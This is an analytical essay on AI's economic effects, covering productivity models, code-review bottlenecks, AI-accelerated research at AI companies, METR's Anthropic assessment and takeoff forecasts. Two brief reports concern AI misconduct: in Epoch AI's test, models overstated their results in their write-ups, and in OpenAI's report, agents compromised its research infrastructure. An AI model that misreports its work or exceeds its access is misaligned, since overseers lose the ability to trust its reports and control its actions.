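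Suppose a law firm pays $1 each for 1,000 AI contract reviews a month, and the price falls to 50 cents. The firm has a limited number of contracts, so it buys 1,100 reviews and spends $550. A software company that was paying $1 each for 1,000 programming tasks finds many more worth doing at 50 cents. It buys 3,000 and spends $1,500. Both use more AI, but the seller's revenue from the law firm falls by 45%, while its revenue from the software company rises by 50%.

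Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. At the old prices, the same usage would have increased revenue by about 52% instead of 47%. The true effect is uncertain because customers might have used less if prices had not fallen.

The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen much faster, by about 13-fold a year in Roodman and Bye's estimate. At that rate, revenue from the same tasks would hold steady only if customers used AI for them 13 times as much each year. Many customers also move to newer, more expensive models, which supports revenue. If they decided that cheap models were good enough and had few further uses for them, revenue could fall even as AI kept spreading, and investors might stop financing new data centres.

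## From tasks done by AI to economic output

AI companies' revenue measures what customers pay for AI, but the gain to the economy depends on how much work AI does and how much cheaper it makes that work. Economists estimate this gain with models that treat what AI can do and how widely people use it as separate inputs. Their results range from an unnoticeable gain to economic growth of 15% a year by 2030.

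### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", which uses a theorem by Charles Hulten. Under this theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity rises by roughly the percentage saving on that task times its share of total spending. If contract review made up 1% of all spending and AI made it 20% cheaper, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.2%.

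Acemoglu started with tasks that researchers had rated as exposed to AI, which made up about 20% of the economy. He assumed that within ten years firms would find AI worth using for 23% of them, the share that Svanberg and colleagues had estimated for computer vision. Experiments with AI tools suggested a saving of about 27% on the labour cost of such tasks, or about 14.4% of their total cost. The gain in productivity over ten years is therefore

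0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or about 0.7%, which is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, contrast this with a reply by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of the inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year. That is about ten times as much, but because the three inputs multiply, each would only have to be a little more than twice as large to produce the difference.

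The 23% figure is probably the weakest of the three, because it comes from vision systems, which usually cost far more to set up than a general model. The list of exposed tasks is also based on what AI seemed able to do in about 2023, so the estimate leaves out anything AI has learned to do since.

### Capability times diffusion

A working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute lets both capability and adoption grow over time. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, distinguish a task, such as contract review, from its instances, such as the review of one contract. The affected share, m, is the fraction of people's work, weighted by pay, that consists of tasks AI can do or help with. The diffusion share, d, is the fraction of instances of those tasks in which someone actually uses AI. Multiplying them gives the share of all instances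 done with AI. If each of those instances brings a gain of a, then

gain in total factor productivity ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The formula includes 0.6, labour's share of national income, because m covers only work that people do. The gain a is a natural logarithm, so 0.30 means that the same money buys 35% more of the task, 0.45 means 57% more, and 0.80 means 2.2 times as much.

| | m | d | Instances done with AI (m × d) | a | Productivity gain |
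|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.4% | 0.30–0.45 | 0.3–0.4% |
| 2030, modest change | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| 2030, substantial change | 0.3 | 0.4 | 12% | 0.45 | 3.2% |
| 2030, extreme change | 0.5 | 0.6 | 30% | 0.80 | 14.4% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios. Their full model uses exact equations instead of this approximation and adds a small effect from faster research. It gives similar productivity gains of 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%, along with the following results for the start of 2030.

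| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because AI makes it profitable to build more capital, such as data centres. In the modest scenario, productivity rises by 0.7% and capital by 2.3%. Capital earns 40% of income, so GDP rises by 0.7% + 0.4 × 2.3% = 1.6%. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors respond strongly to higher returns because companies can finance computing power worldwide and build it in a year or two. If lenders lent less, GDP would rise by less even if AI and its adoption developed as assumed.

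In the extreme scenario, the economy is 32% larger but workers' share of it falls from 60% to 45%, so workers as a group gain almost nothing. Pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5% lower than without AI, and pay in all other jobs is 34% higher.

The inputs for mid-2026 are less certain than they look in the formula. The value of m comes from records of which tasks people use Anthropic's model Claude for, so the capability input partly measures adoption. It excludes tasks that AI could do well but that nobody has given it. The values for 2030 come from ratings of which tasks AI could feasibly do. Part of the rise in m from 0.14 to as much as 0.5 therefore comes from the change in measure and would appear even if AI stopped improving.

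The value of d is a judgment. Korinek and colleagues started with Census Bureau figures on firms that use AI and lowered them to 0.10 because most adopters use AI for only a few tasks. That value may be too low. In the worker survey tracked by the St. Louis Fed, AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours in spring 2026, more than four times the 1.4% of instances in the model and already above the modest scenario's 4% for 2030. The two measures differ, because workers don't always use AI for the whole hour that a chatbot is open, and they may overstate their use. But even if the survey overstates AI use by a factor of two, the modest scenario starts too low.

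### How much depends on adoption

The table below uses Korinek and colleagues' formula to calculate approximate productivity gains in 2030, taking m and a from one scenario and d from another. This calculation is new, because they do not mix the scenarios.

| | d = 0.2 (modest) | d = 0.4 (substantial) | d = 0.6 (extreme) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest m and a | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Substantial m and a | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
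| Extreme m and a | 4.8% | 9.6% | 14.4% |

Very capable AI with little adoption raises productivity by 4.8%, compared with 2.2% for modest AI that people use for most of what it can do. The gain is 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Diffusion accounts for a factor of three, and m and a together account for a factor of almost seven.

This result depends on the ranges that Korinek and colleagues chose, so it does not establish that capability matters more in reality. Adoption has more room to grow from its present level. The researchers cap *m* at 0.62, the share of workers in the office and professional jobs they expect AI to affect. That is about 4.5 times the 2026 value of *m*, while *d* could rise tenfold. The value of *a* also depends on more than capability, since a law firm that has reorganised around AI, as factories did around electric motors, will probably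 save more on each contract than one that has only bought a subscription.

The scenarios also assume fairly fast adoption by historical standards. Their diffusion paths are logistic curves with slopes of about 0.23, 0.51 and 0.74 a year, compared with about 0.12 for the electrification of American factories. Even in the modest scenario, AI spreads through the tasks it can do almost twice as fast as electric motors spread through factories.

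Economic statistics cannot yet show which scenario is closest to reality, because GDP differs by only a few tenths of a percent across the three up to mid-2026. Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects on jobs so far fit both a modest scenario and the very beginning of an extreme one. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers produce results close to the substantial scenario. About 30% expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

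### Weak links

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small savings. When AI makes a large share of tasks much cheaper, the gain depends on how easily the economy can substitute those tasks for others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and the price of writing code falls by 10% relative to the price of checking it, companies will use only about 5% more code for each hour of checking. When σ is below 1, tasks that stay slow or costly are weak links that limit output, however much AI produces of everything else.

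Jones and Tonetti combine the output of all tasks with the formula

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i and αᵢ its weight. With σ at 0.5, this simply means that 1/Y is the sum of αᵢ/Yᵢ, and each task's part of the sum is proportional to its share of total cost. If AI can do a task in unlimited amounts, that task's part falls to zero. When this happens to tasks with a combined cost share of s, 1/Y falls to 1 − s of its old value. For any σ below 1, output rises by the factor

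(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which gives less than 1%.

Jones and Tonetti's calculation assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks do no other work. If those people and the equipment they used could move to the remaining tasks and be just as productive there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s), which changes the exponent from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). The right-hand columns below add this case, which Jones and Tonetti do not calculate.

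| Cost share of tasks that become free | Nobody moves, σ = 0.3 | Nobody moves, σ = 0.5 | Everyone moves, σ = 0.3 | Everyone moves, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 33% (a rough figure for office work) | 19% | 50% | 78% | 125% |
| 50% | 35% | 100% | 169% | 300% |

The effect on output depends heavily on σ and on whether displaced workers find other useful work. Workers need time to change occupations, for example from lawyer to electrician, so the economy would probably start near the left of the table and move right over several years.

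Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing a low σ. First, studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines usually find an elasticity below 1, and σ should be lower still because those estimates also include firms switching whole tasks from people to machines. Second, computers' share of American business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other tasks, businesses would have spent a larger share of their income on it as its price collapsed.

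Weak links may limit the benefits of AI without limiting the harm it can do. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link can be enough to stop a whole chain. Someone could use an AI that excels only at software to hack the financial system, even though excellent software alone would hardly raise GDP. A forecast of slow growth therefore doesn't imply that AI's risks are low.

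### The review queue in software companies

Programming is the best place to look for weak links because AI has already made one of its tasks, writing code, much cheaper. The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied this using records from Jellyfish, a service that companies use to track their engineers' work. In an early version of their study, which covered more than 700 firms, coding agents led firms to write more code but not to ship more software, according to an October Ars Technica article that Slashdot relayed in *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026).

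Chen and Stratton's November revision is slightly more favourable to AI. It covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers from January 2021 to August 2026 (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). Firms began using agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted agents with those that had not yet.

| | Change after a firm adopted coding agents |
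|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Changes submitted for review | +36% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56% |
| Tasks marked as finished | +14% |

The 14% is borderline statistically significant, and firms that pay to monitor their engineers may be better organised than most. But the longer wait for approval supports the weak-link explanation, and so does the firms' response. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut coding labour by 23% and raised review labour by 43%. The right-hand columns of the table above assume that firms move people to the slow task in this way. Such moves are limited here because people already familiar with the code did 83% of reviews, and a firm cannot quickly hire more of them.

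Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate the elasticity between AI and human effort in software at 0.25. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) gives their headline figures as 741% more code and 20% more releases. At that elasticity, the weak-link formula predicts about this increase in releases if writing code used to be 42% of the work. On that assumption, even unlimited code would raise releases by only 20%, so developers already have nearly all the gain available from faster coding alone. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total app use, so users' attention may be a weak link too.

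Neither study establishes how long people will remain the bottleneck. Chen and Stratton ran two simulations of the next five years. If review stays at its current speed, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341%. About 79% of their firms had already adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. Companies could also speed up review by approving code that nobody has read, which would look like faster review in these data until the software failed.

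### Growth as automation continues

Making a fixed set of tasks free raises output once, but lasting growth requires machines to keep taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti also simulate this process. In their model, research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more work, including research.

They base the pace of automation on American history. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call "heroic". By this measure, businesses have automated a little under 2% of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth, because the slowest tasks, or "weak links", soon limit how much output can grow when machines get faster at a fixed list of tasks.

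If AI continues this pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant, and annual growth reaches just 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so limits outside the model would have to slow growth before then.

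Jones and Tonetti give a rough test of whether growth will eventually explode:

Φ ≈ (h + x / (1 − σ)) / g

In this condition, h is how fast people improve at their tasks (0.5% a year), x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the economy's initial growth rate (3%). Growth explodes if Φ is greater than 1. With σ at 0.3, the historical x of 1.7% a year gives a Φ of about 1, and the computer industry's 4% gives about 2. Small changes in the inputs therefore completely change the long-run outcome, but not the next few decades. In January, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) had used a σ of 0.5 and obtained a Φ of 1.4. Growth exploded in that version, but only after about 178 years, and output in 2060 was 19% higher than on the old trend.

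Charles Jones is an author of both this model and the Anthropic scenarios, in one of which growth reaches 15% by 2030. Much of the gap between the model and that scenario comes from the assumed pace of automation. By a rough calculation from the extreme scenario's inputs, AI takes over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year from mid-2026 to 2030, more than twice the computer industry's rate. In the substantial scenario, it takes over about 2.4% a year.

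The models also differ in when firms switch to machines. Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first and the gain builds up as the machine improves. In the extreme scenario, AI is already 55% cheaper than the worker when the firm switches. This could happen if AI improves suddenly, or if firms adopt it long after it becomes worth using. Slow adoption therefore delays the economic gain but makes it larger when firms do switch.

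### Objections to the slow forecast

Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but doubt that people will remain the weak links for long. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a later version of the model, in which σ is 0.2 and growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The post predicts at least 30%. It argues that AI became a general learner about a decade ago, too recently to show up in data that end between 2017 and 2023, and that robots able to do ordinary human work will arrive around 2030. Once machines can do all the tasks that growth requires, human labour no longer limits output, and shortages of inputs such as energy limit it instead.

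The argument follows from the model, because automating every task removes the limit that human labor places on output, whatever the value of σ. Its date is less well supported, because Bayesian Investor extends METR's time-horizon trend, which comes mostly from software tasks, to physical work such as rewiring a building. Progress on tasks that a computer can check is weak evidence of when a robot will be able to do such work.

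Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for assuming that ideas improve all machines in a fixed pattern, when companies have a strong incentive to direct research at whatever is holding them back. Software firms, for example, have bought review tools, though these have not yet cleared the review queue. Coey also objects that the model cannot represent AI that improves itself, because it does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. He adds that decades of past data may not describe research done with AI's help. He concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", and his post does not offer one.

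Korinek and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model, where new ideas never make AI itself better. They therefore have to include any effect of AI on AI research in the values they choose for a. In their extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because its gains take decades to build up. They consider their estimate of the research effect a lower bound.

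### GATE and the investment feedback

Epoch AI's model *GATE* (2025), which links computing power, algorithms and automation to the wider economy, includes a feedback loop that the scenarios leave out. Investment buys more computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks. This raises output, and some of the extra output pays for further investment. In Korinek and colleagues' model, investment also responds to AI, but adding data centres does not increase what AI can do, because m and d follow paths set in advance.

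The feedback could be strong. Suppose computers and robots could do every kind of work, and each $100 of them produced $30 a year after wear and running costs. If the owners reinvested half of that, the stock of machines would grow by 15% a year, and output would grow with it. This growth could continue for as long as energy and materials were available. But if one essential task still needed people, each additional machine would add less than the one before, because more machines would depend on the same workers.

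The results therefore depend heavily on whether AI can eventually do all tasks. Jones and Tonetti list GATE among the models in which automating both production and research can make growth explode, and their own model produces an explosion under similar conditions. Korinek and colleagues compare GATE and Davidson's compute-centric model with their extreme scenario, but their scenarios rule out full automation because AI never affects the work of the 38% of employees outside office and professional jobs.

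GATE also derives the pace of automation from computing power, as a capability-side model does. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on seventy years of history, which includes the time firms spent buying equipment and reorganising. A model that goes directly from computing power to automated work will place the gains too early if firms need as long to reorganise around AI as they did around earlier machines. But if AI can do most of that reorganising itself, a forecast based on history will place the gains too late.

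Physical work is the other large difference. Korinek and colleagues do not allow for rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop their scenarios at 2030. Feedback from investment would have its greatest effect after then, once the extra computing power is built and running.

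## What each approach implies for timelines and takeoff

If businesses take decades to reorganise around AI, as factories did around electric motors, economic growth will probably pick up slowly. AI itself could still improve very fast. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which the automation of AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

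Slow adoption by ordinary firms could delay AI's economic effects without delaying a takeoff in its capabilities. This argument assumes that research improves AI more than customer use does, that a few companies do most of this research, and that those companies can use a new model in their own work as soon as they have built it.

Few people dispute that the research is concentrated, given what it costs in computing power. The other two premises are less secure.

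### How AI companies use their own models

OpenAI's researchers use far more AI than ordinary office workers do. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over a working month that is about $50,000, or roughly 3,000 times what the median firm in Ramp's data spends per employee. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, so the true cost is lower.

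Even at OpenAI, adoption took months. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report in the same series, reports that the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents in January but was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August. Until June, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

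Success rates measure output better than running time does. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents completed, without human help, 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. These rates are estimates, and for its September figures OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes and left out the unclear ones.

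Researchers still choose which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August, and researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI can supply research ideas. It gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention. The test covered only one method, but the result fits OpenAI's description of agents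 that speed up the work surrounding an idea more than they produce ideas.

Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

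The two statements may not conflict, because The News International uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This is a weaker meaning than AI that builds its successors alone. The October statement came with measurements, so it is better evidence for the period it covers.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

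METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

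The estimate falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an artefact. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

Some of the gain may also have been a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites evidence that Mythos costs about five times as much, which suggests a model about five times as large. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so model size is unlikely to explain all of it.

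For takeoff, the most important number is the share of the acceleration that AI itself caused. METR guesses perhaps 80%, with substantial uncertainty. Its reasons are not public because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

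Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic's own figures were similar. In a public document in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

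People were in charge throughout. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

### How much faster the researchers must be

A company's rate of progress can double only if its researchers work much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) bases this calculation on effective compute. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each supplied half of the past growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at the old rate, total progress can double only if algorithms improve three times as fast as before.

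Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and chips for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally,

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the pace with the same chips therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra gets a range of four to nine times after allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration. Good ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report a roughly twelvefold uplift from the company's internal models.

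The match is less impressive than it looks, because the staff were judging their own speed. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), respondents' median estimate was that they worked faster by a factor of 3, but they estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The calculation is also sensitive to the weights. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would take about five times as much labour.

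An estimate based on code output is lower than Cotra's. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In July, METR (2026) used a standard formula to convert this increase into a research uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.8, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. It also leaves out any help AI gives with other work, so it does not contradict Cotra's estimate, but more than half of that estimate would have to come from sources other than writing code.

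Whether the pace keeps rising matters more than its exact level today. The table uses a hypothetical milestone that would have been four years away at the old pace.

| Pace, compared with the old rate | Time to reach the milestone |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times, constant | 3.1 years |
| 2 times, constant | 2 years |
| 3 times, constant | 1.3 years |
| 2 times now, doubling every six months | just under 1 year |

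Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But ideas get harder to find, which works against compounding, so AI's uplift has to keep growing just to keep progress at twice its old pace.

### What could hold research back

In Cotra's formula, a hundred times as much labour would speed up algorithmic progress tenfold even with no extra chips for experiments. If chips and labour are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, the speedup from extra labour alone has a ceiling. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double the pace. Cotra estimates that algorithms are already improving two to three times as fast as before, which would mostly rule out a ceiling this low, but not one somewhat higher.

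OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but its researchers also had much more computing power than in 2025, so the record can't be credited entirely to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

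Some steps also take time no matter how many agents a company has. Suppose one round of research takes ten weeks, including a four-week training run. If AI does the other six weeks of work ten times as fast, the round takes 4.6 weeks, which is only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the round would be only 2.5 times as fast. Companies can shorten the wait by learning from smaller training runs, though results from small runs do not always hold for large ones.

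Waiting for people to make decisions can cause a similar delay. If only a few senior researchers can judge which ideas deserve an expensive run, faster agents will mostly add to the backlog of ideas awaiting review, as coding agents did with code at software companies. Research judgment is also where AI seems to contribute least so far, according to OpenAI's data and Epoch AI's experiment. If models acquire that judgment, one of the main constraints on takeoff will disappear.

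Narayanan's objection that AI now has to learn from real-world use applies less to AI research than to most other work. AI companies can get much of the experience that an AI researcher needs from their own work, such as failed code and experiments that a computer can score, but they cannot get the experience of running a hospital or persuading a judge that way. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and a takeoff might at first produce AI that is excellent at designing AI but much weaker at other work.

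Slow adoption could also cut the investment that pays for chips, though the effect on research would take a year or two to appear. Lower investment would slow a ten-year takeoff a great deal, but it would have much less effect on a takeoff that began in 2027, which would run mainly on chips that companies already have or have ordered.

### The November 2026 forecasts

Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward in November, mainly because of METR's report. They estimated from it that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. In August, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

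All the update's authors now think a *superhuman AI researcher*, their name for AI that a company would choose over the best human research team, will probably arrive in 2027. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They reached the new forecast partly by comparing several simple extrapolations with their full model.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
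|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

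The February date deserves the least weight. The forecasters got it by discarding the great majority of the model's runs, and the remaining runs have unusual settings, such as AI that already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later. They looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

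The other dates are more plausible but not independent of each other. Most come from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's figures and staff surveys, so an error in the evidence from one company would affect nearly the whole table. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, a little later than most of these dates. Companies often miss such targets, although OpenAI says it met its earlier target for an automated research intern on time.

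Every date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but some of the people building AI want one. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September to slow its work on capabilities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a similar appeal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who also wants mandatory safety rules. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

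OpenAI's September report suggests that a slowdown covering only the most advanced model may redirect research more than it reduces it. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model further. During the next week, the computing power for experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers used the freed chips for other experiments, which made up about 85% of the decline.

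### The dispute over self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence. In AI as Normal Technology, they argue that building powerful AI, like deploying it, faces external barriers. The argument is less persuasive for building AI, where the external barriers are mainly chips, time and real-world data. METR's evidence suggests that these have not stopped the pace of progress at Anthropic from roughly doubling.

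Shortly after GPT-5's release in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. This now looks too confident, although METR did not find AI improving itself without people. They accept that if they are mistaken, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". Their view rests on a different account of how technology changes society from that of *AI 2027*, and they doubt that anyone can consistently mix the two.

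Narayanan and Kapoor told the *AI 2027* forecasters that the world in 2027 would look much as it did in 2025. For most people, this could prove correct even if AI companies automate their research that year. The prediction is therefore a good test of their view of adoption, but its success or failure would be weak evidence about whether a capability takeoff has begun.

Their more recent position gives more weight to automated research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and a defence of the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect people and organisations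 to set the pace of AI's effects.

They point to a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. If this gap persists, automated research could produce AI that keeps getting better at programming and mathematics but still can't run an organisation. The AI Futures Project's forecast for AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks requires the gap to close. Epoch AI's failed attempt to get a new training method from AI is evidence that the gap hasn't closed yet, but newer models have come out since that test.

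Slow adoption also gives less protection against misuse than against job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in May 2026 that attackers do not have to go through slow organisational adoption. A criminal can use AI to break into hospital computers as soon as the AI is capable enough, while the hospital may need a year to buy and approve an AI tool for its defence. They propose investing in society's resilience, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call the most neglected defence against AI risks. A fast takeoff would leave less time to build that resilience.

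### Later dates from a wider panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a broader group when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events. Without that assumption, the medians would be the same or later.

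Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The panel's milestone requires less skill, so a stricter definition probably doesn't explain the gap of about two decades, although the word "every" means that a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the milestone for years. The panel also answered about six months before METR published its report on Anthropic. New answers might be earlier, but the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts by only a year or two in response to the report, and a similar change would leave the panel's medians in the 2040s.

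The two groups probably disagree about how far evidence from AI research extends to other work. Forecasters who think an automated researcher would soon find ways to automate everything else can base their timelines for other work on when AI research is automated. Those who think each occupation has its own obstacles, such as missing data or work that is hard to score, will expect decades of separate progress. The evidence from inside AI companies is mostly about the automation of AI research.

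### Four combinations

Fast capability here means AI can replace the best human researchers by about 2028, and slow capability means it can't until the 2040s or later. Fast adoption means most firms reorganise around AI within a few years of it becoming able to do their work, and slow adoption means they take decades.

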